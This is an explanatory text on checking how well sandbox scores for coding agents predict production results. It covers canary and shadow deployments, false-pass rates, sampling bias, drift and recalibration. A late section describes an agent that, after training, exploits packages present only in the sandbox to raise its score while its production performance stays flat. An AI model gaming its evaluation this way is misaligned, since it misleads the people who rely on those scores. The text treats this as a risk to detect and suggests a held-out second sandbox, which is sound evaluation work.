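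The number of requests a canary release handles matters more than its share of traffic. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, a canary that handles 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of triggering it at least once. After 3,000 requests, the chance is 95%. A service with little traffic may take weeks to handle that many. A short canary will also miss faults that depend on time, such as one that appears only when the company replaces a login secret, which it does every three months.

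A canary sends different requests to the two versions, so one may receive harder requests by chance. Shadow deployment, which *REAP* (2026) describes for coding agents, avoids this by running the new version beside the old one on copies of the same real requests. Users see only the old version's replies, but the team can compare both versions' replies to each request.

Shadow deployment suits programs that only read data. If a shadow program placed orders, customers would receive each order twice, so the team has to block its orders or send them to a simulated shop. The riskiest part of the program is then subject to the same problems as other tests that use simulated services.

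Teams can also use releases to check the sandbox itself. Each released program already has a sandbox verdict, and monitoring shows how it performs in production, so comparing the two takes little extra work. But teams normally release only code that passed, so this comparison can find false passes but not false failures. To find false failures, a team could run a random sample of rejected programs in a close copy of production.

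### Unsafe, unusual and outdated production runs

Some programs are too dangerous to try in production, because a fault could delete records, charge customers or stop a machine. A team can run them with test accounts, read-only permissions or a masked copy of the data. The team can then check the sandbox's scores against those results, but this doesn't measure how the safer environment differs from production.

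Choosing only safe programs for production runs leads to another error. Suppose 90% of a team's programs only read data and have a false-pass rate of 2%, while the other 10% change data and have a rate of 20%. The overall rate is 3.8%, but if the team tests only the read-only programs, it will estimate 2%. The team should estimate each group's rate separately. If it can't test the riskier group in production, it should report that it has no production evidence for that group.

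Production runs may also be unrepresentative because the programs came from the wrong tasks. *REAP* notes that public coding benchmarks are mostly Python tasks with structured descriptions, while developers at work use many languages and often type short, vague requests. A correction based on benchmark tasks might not apply to developers' everyday work.

Production also changes, so a correction measured in January may be wrong by June. *ClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on live websites, warns that sites change their layouts, show different versions to different visitors and block automated programs. Its results therefore can't be guaranteed to repeat exactly, although it saves screenshots and network traffic so that others can check what happened.

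One answer is to keep making a few paired runs. If a team makes 20 a week and its sandbox gives a false pass in 3% of them, it will see fewer than one false pass a week on average. If a change in production raises the rate to 15%, the team will see about three. A single bad week could be chance, but two or three in a row would justify a new calibration.

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), which covers experiments with conversational assistants, fixes the calibration before the live experiment begins so that the results can't influence the forecast. It also reports cases where the offline score predicted an improvement but the live test found a decline, or the reverse. A team that adjusts its sandbox after each wrong forecast needs new production runs to test whether the adjustments improved its forecasts.

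### Agreement may not survive training

A sandbox score that predicted production performance well before training may predict it less well afterwards, because the agent may have learned habits that help only in the sandbox. Suppose an agent's success rate is 80% in the sandbox and 77% in production. After training, it exploits packages that exist only in the sandbox, and its sandbox rate rises to 90% while its production rate stays at 77%. Subtracting the original three-point gap from the new sandbox rate would predict 87% in production, which is ten points too high.

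Kadian and colleagues' figures are consistent with this concern. The competition simulator let robots slide along walls. It overestimated the route scores of the three agents trained with sliding by an average of 0.16, compared with 0.08 for the six trained without it. The groups were small and had also trained with different amounts of random movement error, so sliding may not explain the whole difference.

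Choosing the best of many agents or programs by sandbox score can have a similar effect without any training. The winner is more likely than the others to have benefited from a fault in the sandbox, so its score tends to overstate its performance in production.

Developers should therefore repeat the paired runs with the trained agent rather than rely on results from its predecessor. If production runs are scarce, they can first test the agent in a second sandbox that they never use for training, with different packages, paths and simulated services. If the training score keeps rising while the score in the second sandbox stays flat, the agent is probably learning the quirks of its training sandbox, and the old correction no longer applies.
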